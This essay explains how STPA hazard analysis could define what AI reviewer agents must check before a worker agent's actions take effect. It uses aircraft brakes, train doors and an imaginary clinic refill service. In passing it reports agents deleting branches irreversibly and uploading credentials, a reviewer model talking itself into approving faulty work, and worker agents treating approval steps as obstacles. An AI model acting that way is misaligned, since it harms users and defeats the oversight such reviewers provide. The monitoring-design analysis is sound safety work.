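# Using control-based hazard analysis to define what AI reviewer agents must check

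## Reviewer agents and the idea of safety as control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering concerned with identifying how a system could cause harm before it does. It was developed through work on aircraft, cars and other machinery in which software and people share control. Many AI products now divide control in a similar way, with one AI agent doing the work and another checking its actions before they take effect. STPA is one possible way to define what the second agent needs to check.

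Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, the parallel versions of a codebase that people create as they work. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. A second agent receives the command and an instruction to check that it is safe. Apart from that instruction, the case comes from an internal incident log used in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.

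The command is valid, and a search for malicious code would find none. But the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant to delete only the copies on one laptop. Nobody has told the second agent which of these facts should determine whether the command is safe.

A worker agent carries out the task and proposes or takes actions. A reviewer agent inspects the worker's proposal or output and can approve it, return it or escalate it to a person. Both run on AI models, so both exercise judgement and can get it wrong. A gate is ordinary program code that blocks or permits an action by a fixed rule. Google's Chrome browser combines all three. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that chooses the next action on a web page (the worker), a separate "User Alignment Critic" that vetoes actions that do not serve the user's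 stated goal (the reviewer), and a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, that the agent cannot enter until the user confirms (a gate).

People often fail to distinguish reviewers from gates. *VReAct* (2026), a proposal for building checks into agents, argues that "verification" now covers anything from self-critique to formal proof, and that many systems mix fixed checks with model judgement, with only the combined effect reported. Readers then cannot tell how much of the protection comes from the fixed checks, which behave the same way every time.

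Most of an agent's actions may never reach a reviewer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, an environment with limits enforced by software. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 needed to cross its boundary, and the reviewer agent denied seven of them. The paper argues for a separate reviewer because training pushes the working agent to finish its task, and that pressure tends to make it treat an approval step as another obstacle.

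### Why machines now review machines

Workers produce more than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally checks before they go in) was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of human reviewers had grown only by a factor of 1.5.

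The company made up most of the difference with software. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. More human approvals also came without a comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but developers can only reverse mistakes that somebody notices. The company was also a keen adopter of AI and had no cap on its AI spending. In a broader survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review in 2026, up from 17% the year before.

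The other reason for using reviewer agents is that people are poor at reviewing permission prompts. Claude Code's users accept 97% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 89%. The testers worked in a mock environment where they had nothing to lose, so the owner of a live database would probably do better. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, but in August 2026 it began making machine review the default for its individual and team subscribers.

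### How reviewers get their instructions

The loosest instructions to a reviewer agent are a single line. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* shows a developer asking only for a review "for security regressions". A developer can also leave standing guidelines in a file named AGENTS.md. OpenAI's sample has two: keep personal data out of the logs, and verify that every route into the application passes through the login check. These are good, concrete duties, but there is no explanation of why these two were chosen or why there are only two.

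Agents that review actions rather than finished code usually work from a policy document. The policy in OpenAI's *Auto-review* aims to stop the agent under review from sending private data to untrusted destinations, hunting for credentials, weakening security in broad or lasting ways, and causing destruction that carries a significant risk of being permanent. Companies can substitute their own wording. Anthropic's reviewer works from a fixed template that explains how to establish what a command would do and whether the user authorised it. The template is filled in with a description of which systems count as trusted, more than twenty rules for blocking, and a short list of exceptions.

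Much of what reviewers are told to check comes from past failures. Anthropic's log includes the deleted branches, an engineer's access token that an agent uploaded to a computing cluster, and an attempt to alter the structure of a production database. Engineers also revise reviewers' prompts in response to failures. In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer wrote about agents that build whole applications and reported that Claude was a poor tester at first. It would identify a real fault, then produce reasons to treat it as minor and approve the work. The engineer repeatedly read the logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt. It also helped to ask whether a design followed stated principles instead of whether it was beautiful.

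All of this is sensible and surely better than a bare request to be careful, but it gives no reason to think the list is complete. An incident log covers only the accidents a company has already had. Anthropic concedes, about its list of permissions too broad to leave switched on, that any such list will have gaps. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) traces the problem back to prompts that neither clearly define the task nor give criteria for verifying the result.

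Few people check the instructions themselves, either. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 2,870 pull requests involving agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, and found that 71.9% of the changes got no substantive review. When an AI did review a change, 39.5% of the time it described the change without judging it. The researchers also tested three widely used coding agents against 1,962 concerns they had verified by hand, and the agents found between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. It is hard to know how much the agents missed because they were incapable of finding it, and how much because they lacked a clear statement of what to look for. Hazard analysis could help only by supplying that statement.

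### Harm without a broken part

Traditional hazard analysis focuses on component failures. In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst asks how each component might fail and traces the effects on the rest of the system. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, a tank might burst because moisture gets in and corrodes the metal until the weakened wall gives way under pressure. A thicker wall or a barrier around the tank interrupts this chain. Given a probability for each failure, the analyst can calculate the probability of the accident.

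In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) accept that this works well enough for the electromechanical systems that engineers used to build. They explain that it assumes components operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together. It also assumes failures are random enough to have a probability, which Leveson and Thomas say is not true of software or people. The independence assumption should concern anyone who combines several AI reviewers. Two reviewers that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their mistakes are unrelated, and two copies of one model looking at the same evidence will probably make related mistakes.

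The larger difficulty is that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut off its descent engines the moment it touched down, which sensors in its legs were meant to detect. The sensors were also expected to give a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

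Leveson and Thomas give a more everyday example from Washington state, where a car rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the device worked exactly as designed and disabled them once the ferries moved. The ferry system came to a halt until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson built STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) around such cases. It treats an accident as a result of inadequate control. Control can be inadequate because, for example, a part breaks, a requirement is missing, or two sound components interact badly. On this view, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts fit together and cannot be found by inspecting them one at a time. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with air traffic. Even if every airline had excellent aircraft and crews,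 there would be chaos if they all chose to land in Chicago at five in the afternoon. Air traffic control exists to enforce a minimum distance between aircraft, which no single airline can guarantee.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to AI. It argues that a model's benchmark score and its robustness to odd inputs are both properties of a component. Good results on both are necessary but do not establish that a deployed system is safe. For a reviewer, an 89% catch rate measures how well the model recognises the kind of command in the test, but not whether those commands are the ones that matter in a particular hospital or bank. Component performance still matters, because no analysis of the surrounding system will fix a reviewer that misses half of what it should catch.

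### The control loop

STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. A controller is anything that decides on and issues commands, such as a person, a program, an AI agent or an organisation. Its commands are called control actions, and the thing they act on is the controlled process. Feedback is the information that comes back from that process. The controller uses feedback, along with other information, to form a process model, which is its representation of the controlled process and may be wrong. A thermostat's process model, for example, is a temperature reading. The controller then uses its process model to choose its next control action. If a pilot believes the aircraft is descending when it is climbing, they can give a command that would be reasonable in a descent but is wrong in a climb.

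In the branch-deletion case, the reviewer agent is a controller whose control actions are to approve or block commands. The controlled process is the worker and, through the worker, the shared repository. The designers choose what feedback the reviewer gets. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the worker's commands, but not the worker's explanations or the results of earlier commands. The designers remove these so that neither a persuasive worker nor a hostile web page can persuade the reviewer to approve a command it should block. This also makes the reviewer's process model less complete. If a command names a job that the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the worker looked the name up or invented it.

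By August 2026 Anthropic had restored one piece of feedback to the reviewer, which now gets the current state of the repository before any command that could discard unsaved work. Rewording the prompt could not have given it that information.

The loop also shows what is wrong with the instruction "check that this is safe". Leveson and Thomas warn beginners against writing down hazards like "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight", because the whole job is to say what counts as unsafe. A usable instruction has to name a state of the system, such as the shared repository losing work that nobody has another copy of. An analyst can then work out which approvals would cause that state and what a reviewer would have to know to withhold them.

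### Where STPA comes from

STPA turns this questioning into a four-step procedure. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it from STAMP with John Thomas, also of MIT. Their March 2018 handbook teaches the method to working engineers. In March 2025 the engineering society SAE International issued a standard for it, J3307. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) explains that government bodies, large organisations and supply chains had begun to require STPA and needed a definition to cite in contracts. J3307 sets out what an analysis must contain, and a companion document, J3187, covers how to do one, according to MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025). SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) also covers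 systems with no machinery, and gives the example of Google Maps, where the controlled process is purely data.

So the standard doesn't rule out a system of AI agents, but whether STPA can specify what each reviewer in such a system must guard against is still an open question. To show that it can, the procedure has to produce duties specific enough to write into one reviewer's instructions, each traceable to a harm that somebody wants to prevent. We also need evidence that these are the right duties and that they cover dangers that a sensible policy document and a log of past incidents would have missed.

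## How STPA turns losses into responsibilities and constraints

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the procedure with an airliner's wheel brakes. Both the pilots and a computer, the brake system control unit (BSCU), can operate the brakes. The BSCU's anti-skid function pulses them when the aircraft starts to skid, and its Autobrake function applies them automatically when the aircraft lands or abandons a takeoff. The pilots set up the BSCU, monitor it and can switch it off, so the example already includes software that acts and people who are supposed to notice when it acts wrongly.

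### Step one: losses, hazards and system constraints

In STPA, stakeholders first say what they value, and the analyst turns each of those things into a loss. For aviation, the list in Leveson and Thomas includes death or injury (L-1), damage to the aircraft (L-2), mission failure (L-4) and loss of customer satisfaction (L-5). The analyst states losses without mentioning components or causes, so "brake failure" and "human error" do not belong on the list.

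Losses can be of any kind. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) uses the example of a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers. The losses include a patient's death or serious injury, a leak of patient records, and pain that the pump fails to relieve. The last is easy to forget, but an analysis that listed only death and injury would not identify a problem with a pump that never delivered any drug, because that pump would never cause an overdose. An analysis with the same gap would also miss the problem with a reviewer agent that blocks everything.

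The next task is to find the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. STPA separates hazards from losses because designers can do something about hazards. Whether a radioactive release from a nuclear plant kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on where people live, which the plant's engineers don't control. They do control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in. "Aircraft in flight" can lead to a loss, but it isn't a hazard because an aircraft has to fly to do its job.

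Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, each with its losses in brackets. H-4, the hazard that concerns the brakes, is that an aircraft on the ground gets too close to something else, which can lead to L-1, L-2 and L-5. H-4 deliberately doesn't mention brakes, because an analyst who had written "brake failure" would look for broken brakes and would be likely to miss a working brake that came on at the wrong moment.

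The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint on the whole system. If the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation, the constraint is that aircraft must maintain it. A second form of constraint requires the system to detect the hazard and limit the loss if the hazard occurs anyway. For separation, something must detect when two aircraft are too close and act to prevent a collision. If a designer wrote only the first form, a system could meet it on paper and still have no way to detect violations. Neither form names a solution, because requiring a collision avoidance system this early would rule out alternatives that might be better.

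H-4 is still too broad to hand to anyone. The analyst can break it down by asking what has to be under control for the aircraft to keep its distance on the ground, and the answer is deceleration, acceleration and steering. Leveson and Thomas get ten sub-hazards this way. Three concern deceleration:

- H-4.1: the aircraft slows too little when it lands, abandons a takeoff or taxis.
- H-4.2: it slows unevenly and swings towards other objects.
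- H-4.3: it slows during takeoff after passing V1, the speed by which the crew must have decided whether to abandon the takeoff.

Each has a matching constraint. SC-6.1 requires the aircraft to slow at no less than a certain rate, starting within a certain number of seconds of landing or abandoning a takeoff. SC-6.2 allows uneven slowing only if the crew keeps directional control and the aircraft stays on the paved surface. SC-6.3 forbids slowing after V1 during takeoff. The handbook lists the figures in SC-6.1 as "TBD" (to be determined). STPA can establish that a limit is needed and what it applies to, but the figure has to come from somewhere else, such as test data or the length of the runway.

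### Step two: who is responsible for what

The three constraints are about the aircraft as a whole, which can't be given instructions, so step two identifies the controllers that must enforce them. It begins with a diagram called the control structure, in which authority runs from top to bottom. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. In the braking example, the flight crew is at the top, the BSCU is below it and the physical brakes are at the bottom. Another arrow shows that the crew can bypass the BSCU and brake by hand.

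The first version of the control structure diagram should be crude. Two or three pilots can appear as one "flight crew", and dozens of switches as one command. An arrow means only that a channel exists or will exist, not that the controller will always send the command or that anyone will obey it. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing even this crude diagram can expose flaws, such as a controller that issues commands without the feedback it needs to choose them safely, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same component.

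Next, the analyst works out what each controller must do so that, together with the others, the constraints hold. Those tasks are its responsibilities, and identifying them is the most important step for anyone writing instructions for a reviewer.

| | Controller or component | Responsibility | Constraints it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | Wheel brakes | Slow the wheels when the BSCU or the crew commands it | SC-6.1 |
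| R-2 | BSCU | Apply the brakes when the crew asks | SC-6.1 |
| R-3 | BSCU | Pulse the brakes in a skid | SC-6.2 |
| R-4 | BSCU | Brake automatically on landing or an abandoned takeoff | SC-6.1 |
| R-5 | Crew | Decide when the aircraft needs to brake | SC-6.1, SC-6.3 |
| R-6 | Crew | Choose between Autobrake, normal and manual braking | SC-6.1 |
| R-7 | Crew | Set up the BSCU and Autobrake in advance | SC-6.1 |
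| R-8 | Crew | Watch the braking and, if it malfunctions, disable the BSCU and brake by hand | SC-6.1, SC-6.2 |

SC-6.1 appears in seven of the eight rows, but each of those rows describes a different job. Slowing down in time depends on the crew making the right choice beforehand, the computer recognising a landing, and the brakes responding. By contrast, if two reviewer agents are both instructed to check that an action is safe, they share a constraint that nobody has divided into separate jobs.

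The responsibilities determine which control actions must exist. If the crew is to decide when and how to brake (R-5 and R-6), it needs a way to brake manually. It also needs ways to arm and set the BSCU (R-6 and R-7) and to disarm it (R-8).

Responsibilities also determine the feedback a controller needs. The analyst first asks what the controller would have to know to carry out the responsibility, which gives the contents of its process model, and then asks what information could provide that knowledge.

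| Responsibility | What the controller has to know | Feedback that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| R-2, braking on request | The crew has asked for braking | Brake pedal position |
| R-3, anti-skid | The aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds, inertial motion sensors |
| R-4, Autobrake | The aircraft has landed, or the crew has abandoned the takeoff | Weight on the wheels, throttle lever angle |
| R-8, monitoring | The BSCU is malfunctioning | Fault reports from the BSCU |

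In STPA, the analyst starts with a controller's responsibilities, then works out what the controller must know to meet them and what data would supply that knowledge. Starting with whatever data is available risks leaving out something the controller needs. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, at first could not see the state of the repository. If someone had written down "prevent the loss of unsaved work" as a responsibility and then asked what the reviewer would need to know, they would probably have noticed the gap during design.

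The right-hand column contains evidence about the world, which may not match what is actually happening. For example, weight on the wheels usually means that an aircraft has landed. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that the weight switches did not trigger, so the thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed and called for high engine power to stop faster. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it ran into a highway embankment.

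### Step three: unsafe control actions

Responsibilities describe what each controller is for. Step three looks at each command a controller can give and asks how that command could lead to one of the hazards. An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that does so in a particular context and a worst-case environment. It can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give the command, and its absence leads to a hazard.
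- The controller gives the command, and this leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives a command that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. This applies only to commands that have a duration, such as holding the brakes on.

Leveson and Thomas write every UCA in five parts. In "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3]", the parts are, in order, the source of the command, the type of unsafe action, the command itself, the context and the link to a hazard. The context makes this command unsafe, since Autobrake should brake after a landing. If a command were unsafe in every context, engineers would leave it out of the design.

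Beginners tend to leave out the context in one of two ways. Some write the outcome in its place, as in "provides Brake command resulting in a collision", which doesn't specify when Autobrake should not brake. Others write what the controller believed, as in "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". A mistaken belief is only one possible cause of the braking, and Autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff for any reason, including a wiring fault or a programming error.

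Even STPA's official categories can leave out the context that makes an action unsafe. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), an MIT doctoral thesis, gives the example of a space station's robotic arm that captures a visiting vehicle "too early". An engineer can do little with that description, but "while the vehicle's thrusters are on" is a condition that somebody can detect and build a rule around.

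Once a UCA has a proper context, the analyst inverts it to get a controller constraint, much as inverting a hazard gives a system constraint. Leveson and Thomas derive the six constraints below for Autobrake. The landing roll is the period after touchdown when the aircraft slows on the runway.

| No. | Unsafe control action (UCA) | Controller constraint (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not brake in the landing roll although the crew has armed the BSCU | Must brake in the landing roll when the crew has armed the BSCU |
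| 2 | Brakes during a normal takeoff | Must not brake during a normal takeoff |
| 3 | Starts braking too late after touchdown | Must start within a set time of touchdown |
| 4 | Stops braking before the aircraft is down to taxi speed | Must keep braking until taxi speed |
| 5 | Brakes too weakly in the landing roll | Must brake at or above a set level |
| 6 | Brakes unevenly in the landing roll | Must not brake unevenly in the landing roll |

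The entries in the right-hand column are close to the form a reviewer's instructions would need. Each applies to one named controller and states a command and the circumstances. Each can also be traced to a loss. C-2 exists because of UCA-2, which can lead to H-4.3, a sub-hazard of H-4, which can lead to loss of life. Anyone who wants to delete C-2 can therefore see which hazard and loss it helps prevent.

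C-2 also shows what step three adds to step two. In the table of responsibilities, SC-6.3 (no slowing after V1 during takeoff) appears only once, against the crew's duty to decide when the aircraft needs to brake. None of the BSCU's three responsibilities refers to it. But Autobrake can apply the brakes automatically, so it can break SC-6.3 even when the crew makes no mistakes. This problem emerged only in step three, when the analysis moved from what each controller is supposed to achieve to how each command could do harm.

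Inversion is easy to do without thinking, so the results need checking. In the last row, SC-6.2 allows uneven slowing as long as the aircraft stays under control and on the pavement, but C-6 bans any uneven braking in the landing roll. If the anti-skid function had to ease the brakes on one side only, it could satisfy SC-6.2 and still violate C-6. Only someone who knows the brakes can tell whether the stricter rule is intentional or the context of UCA-6 needs another clause.

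### Counting the questions

Because there are four types, the analyst knows in advance to ask four questions about each control action. Each question has a table cell that can hold any number of entries, including none.

Autobrake's brake command has six UCAs across four slots, with one for not braking, three for braking (during takeoff, too weakly, or unevenly), one for timing and one for duration. Leveson and Thomas list three more for the crew's command to power off the BSCU. The crew might fail to power it off when the brakes are behaving abnormally, power it off when the brakes are working normally and the aircraft needs anti-skid, or power it off too early, before Autobrake or anti-skid has finished. The duration slot is empty because powering off is momentary. Both tables are only partial examples.

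STPA uses the same four questions and the same five-part sentences for the human crew as for the computer. The procedure doesn't depend on what a controller is made of, which is much of the reason to think it could apply to an AI agent.

A system with ten commands has 40 slots, which gives people a list of questions they can finish, unlike the open-ended "what could go wrong?" If they consider every question, later readers can treat an empty slot as one that was checked rather than overlooked. Leveson and Thomas advise rechecking every slot marked "not applicable."

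### What "provably complete" covers

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as "provably complete", meaning that no unsafe control action falls outside them. This is a strong claim for a method of finding accidents, and its scope needs careful interpretation.

Thomas's 2013 thesis gives a mathematical version of STPA in which a hazardous control action has four parts, (SC, T, CA, Co): the source controller, the type, the control action and the context. T can only be "provided" or "not provided", because at any moment a controller is either giving a command or not giving it. Timing is therefore recorded as part of the context or in an extra column beside it. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, pictures the four types of unsafe control action as a fence around the safe version of a command. Outside the fence are leaving the command out, giving it too early or too late, cutting it short,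 holding it too long, and making it too strong or too weak.

If two types are enough for the proof, the other two are there to help people think. Thomas found that analysts consider more cases when "too early" and "too late" have their own headings. Early applications of STPA also lacked "applied too long", which was added in 2011 after a more systematic procedure found hazardous commands that earlier work had missed. Those commands already fit logically under "provided", but nothing had prompted analysts to look for them there.

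So the proof guarantees only that every unsafe command in the control structure has a slot. An analyst may still leave the slot empty, and commands missing from the control structure have no slot at all. An aircraft's brakes accept a short, fixed list of commands, but a coding agent can write and run its own programs, so its analyst will have to group commands under broad headings such as "delete" or "send outside the company". Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with broad actions anyway, for example a climb rather than each lever involved in climbing. With an AI agent, there may be no complete list of specific actions to work through afterwards.

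The biggest gap is the context. The four types are complete, and an analyst can use them to ask when braking would be dangerous, but somebody still had to think of "during a normal takeoff." The list of contexts can't be complete, because there is no limit to the number of circumstances that might matter.

### Context tables

Thomas's thesis describes a method meant to make the search for contexts less dependent on inspiration. The analyst splits each context into variables and values. For example, "the train is moving" becomes the variable "train motion" with the value "moving", which suggests considering the value "stopped" and then other variables, such as the train's location. The analyst takes the first variables from the hazards, combines every value of each variable with every value of the others, and judges each combination.

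The main example is a train door controller with three hazards: the doors close on somebody, they open while the train is moving or away from a station, or people cannot get out in an emergency. These hazards involve four variables with two values each, which gives 16 contexts. For each context, the analyst asks whether giving the command to open the doors would be hazardous, including too early or too late, and then whether not giving it would be hazardous. The table below shows the answers to the second question. The thesis merges rows where a variable makes no difference, and the last column shows how many of the 16 contexts each row covers.

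| Train | Emergency | Position | Doorway | Hazardous not to open? | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | No | At platform | Clear | No | 1 |
| Stopped | No | Not at platform | Clear | No | 1 |
| Stopped | No | At platform | Person in it | Yes | 1 |
| Stopped | No | Not at platform | Person in it | No | 1 |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | Yes | 4 |
| Moving | Either | Either | Either | No | 8 |

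The two rows marked "yes" become UCAs, and each row already gives the UCA's context. The rows marked "no" are also worth keeping because some rest on assumptions. In the fourth row, a person is stuck in the doors of a train that has stopped away from a platform. Thomas assumes it is better to keep the doors shut and alert staff than to let the person fall out. If the train has no staff, the answer in that row might change.

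The tables also reveal conflicts. Suppose a moving train catches fire. Opening the doors is hazardous, but keeping them shut may trap people with the fire. No rule for the door controller can resolve this well, so other parts of the design must address it, such as brakes that stop the train quickly and a way through to the next carriage.

The thesis gives this a precise form. Let HP be true when giving command CA in context Co causes a hazard, and let HNP be true when not giving it causes one. Let R be true when the controller is required to give the command. Then safe requirements have to satisfy two conditions in every context:

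HP → not R

HNP → R

A command must not be required in any context where giving it would cause a hazard (HP), and it must be required wherever not giving it would cause one (HNP). If HP and HNP are both true in some context, no set of requirements R can satisfy both conditions. A computer can find every such context automatically, but it usually cannot resolve the conflict, because that requires changing the design.

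Thomas found real examples in an analysis of a nuclear power plant. The command was to close the valve on the main steam line, which isolates a steam generator when something leaks. The analysis used four variables: whether a steam generator tube had ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe was leaking, whether the steam line was leaking, and whether backup cooling was adequate. In seven of the 16 contexts, closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous. All seven combined a leak or rupture with inadequate backup cooling. Closing the valve would remove a way of cooling the reactor, and leaving it open could spread radioactive material or drain the steam generator.

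After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that earlier safety analyses of this valve may never have considered those seven contexts. The thesis suggests leaving the valve open if the only problem is a ruptured tube and closing it in the other six cases. Existing controllers do not account for the state of the backup cooling and may close the valve after any rupture. The suggestions were provisional and needed checking by experts, and the case study came from one of the method's developers. Still, the table led to a specific question that people who knew the plant do not seem to have been ready to answer.

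### How fast the tables grow

The number of contexts is the product of the number of values each variable can take. Four variables with two values each give 16 contexts, and each additional two-valued variable doubles the total. A real door controller receives sensor readings rather than a single "emergency" input. Thomas's more detailed version of the door table has ten columns for these readings, covering obstruction, speed, alignment with the platform, fire, smoke and gas. With two values per column, the table has 1,024 rows. Adding a third value to each column, for a sensor that fails to report, would bring the total to 59,049.

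Nobody is going to judge 59,049 rows by hand. The thesis offers several ways to avoid it:

- Keep the variables abstract. "Emergency" can stand for anything that requires people to leave the train, whatever the cause.
- Reduce continuous quantities to the distinction that matters, such as moving or stopped.
- Merge the rows in which a variable makes no difference.
- Write a few general rules and let software fill in the table from them. Thomas reports doing this for tables with hundreds of rows.
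- Judge only the small abstract table, define how the sensor readings relate to its variables, and let software generate the detailed version.

All of these save work on the rows, but they cannot ensure that the columns are complete. Software can confirm that a table includes every combination of the variables in it, but it cannot detect a missing variable. The values listed for a variable can also be incomplete. For example, "open" and "closed" leave out a door that is partly open. Thomas acknowledges that the method still relies on the user to identify the relevant variables and values, but argues that every other method does too, so the only choice is whether to do it explicitly, in a table that others can inspect, or implicitly, in somebody's head. That seems right, but it means that a finished context table is complete only relative to the variables and values its author thought of.

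The tables also show what information a controller needs. If the danger of a command depends on a variable, the controller that gives the command must have that variable in its process model. Each column that affects the answer is such a variable, so an analyst can compare these columns with the feedback the controller actually receives.

### Why safeguards don't shorten the list

Leveson and Thomas's rule is that an existing safeguard is never a reason to leave out a UCA. For example, they keep UCA-1, in which Autobrake fails to brake after landing, on the list. An engineer might object that UCA-1 cannot lead to a hazard because the pilots would notice and brake by hand, but that separate way to brake is an existing safeguard.

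One reason is that STPA is a worst-case analysis, and in the worst case the safeguard does not work, is not enough or does not suit the situation. Another is that nobody would deliberately design Autobrake to fail just because the pilots could cope. The rule also lets analysts start before anyone has chosen the safeguards, then use the list to judge whether the proposed safeguards are adequate.

The rule matters even more when several controllers check one another. Suppose a worker agent can delete files, a reviewer agent approves deletions, and a gate blocks deletions in certain folders. The worker's designers could leave out its unsafe deletions, expecting the reviewer to catch them. The reviewer's designers could leave out unsafe approvals because of the gate, and the gate's author could keep it short because of the reviewer. Each decision looks reasonable, but together they leave a dangerous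 deletion that no specification covers.

The drawback is a longer list with no indication of probability. A UCA that three independent safeguards would have to miss looks the same on the list as one with no safeguards behind it. Leveson and Thomas allow analysts to rank results by the losses they lead to, so a UCA that could kill someone can come before one that would annoy a customer, but this ranking reflects only severity.

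### How to find a missing constraint

Once the constraints, responsibilities, control actions and feedback are written down, an analyst can look for what is missing. A missing constraint is a safety constraint that nothing in the design enforces, and it takes one of two forms.

In one form, the constraint exists at the level of the system but no controller is responsible for it. The braking example comes close to this, because SC-6.3 depends entirely on R-5, the crew's duty to decide when the aircraft needs to brake. If R-5 were deleted from the table, the seven remaining responsibilities would all look sensible, but SC-6.3 would no longer appear in the right-hand column. Someone reading the responsibilities one at a time would have no reason to notice. Finding the gap requires going through the constraints and checking that a controller is responsible for each.

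In the other form, a controller has the responsibility but lacks the control action or the feedback to fulfil it. R-8 requires the crew to watch the braking and to disable the BSCU if it malfunctions. The crew may not notice a malfunction if the BSCU doesn't report faults, and they can't respond to one if they have no way to switch it off. In both cases the documentation would still list R-8, and an auditor who checked only that somebody had the responsibility would be satisfied. A reviewer agent responsible for protecting unsaved work would pass the same check even if it couldn't see which work was unsaved.

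The review checklist in Leveson and Thomas covers both forms. Analysts look for gaps and conflicts in the responsibilities, then confirm that the diagram includes the control actions and feedback each responsibility needs. In his 2024 slides, Thomas traces the underlying idea to the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, who gave four conditions for controlling any system: the controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. A constraint with no owner fails the first condition, a responsibility without its control action fails the second, and one without its feedback fails the third.

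These checks compare one list with another, so they cannot reveal a hazard that nobody wrote down in step one. But if an analyst finds a UCA that is plainly dangerous and doesn't lead to any listed hazard, the list is probably missing one. Leveson and Thomas advise going back to add or revise a hazard in that case, and they expect analysts to repeat the steps.

Controllers can also break constraints that are complete and correctly assigned. In step four, analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not take effect. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for these scenarios, similar to the five-part form for UCAs, so that people reviewing an analysis can look for gaps there too.

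## A worked example: deriving the duties of two AI reviewers

The example is an imaginary clinic's prescription-refill service, which is small enough to analyse from start to finish. Its rules illustrate STPA and are not clinical guidance.

Patients ask the clinic for more of a medicine they already take. A worker agent reads each request and the patient's chart and proposes an order. Two reviewer agents then inspect the order. Reviewer A checks whether this drug at this dose suits this patient now. Reviewer B checks identity and whether the records are current. Once both approve, a gate releases the order to the clinic's own pharmacy. A pharmacist takes escalations and can phone the prescriber, authorise an order or refuse it. The worker can also cancel orders and message patients, and in the first sketch of the service nobody checks either action.

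Utah has a real service of this kind. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company Doctronic use several AI agents to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. A physician has to check the renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. By October 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) described pilots by three more companies. The public documents about Doctronic are useful for checking whether the imaginary clinic leaves out something that matters in a real one.

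### Losses and hazards

The clinic wants to avoid three losses, and each has one hazard. Inverting the hazards gives three constraints on the whole service.

| Loss | Hazard | System constraint |
|---|---|---|
| L-1: a medicine harms a patient | H-1: the service has released an order that the patient's current health or treatment plan rules out | SC-1: every released order must fit the patient's current health and treatment plan |
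| L-2: a patient goes without a medicine they need | H-2: a patient who still needs a medicine reaches the end of their supply with no new order released | SC-2: the service must release an order for a needed medicine before the supply ends |
| L-3: somebody learns private details about a patient | H-3: a patient's details are where someone with no right to them can read them | SC-3: only people with a right to a patient's details may be able to read them |

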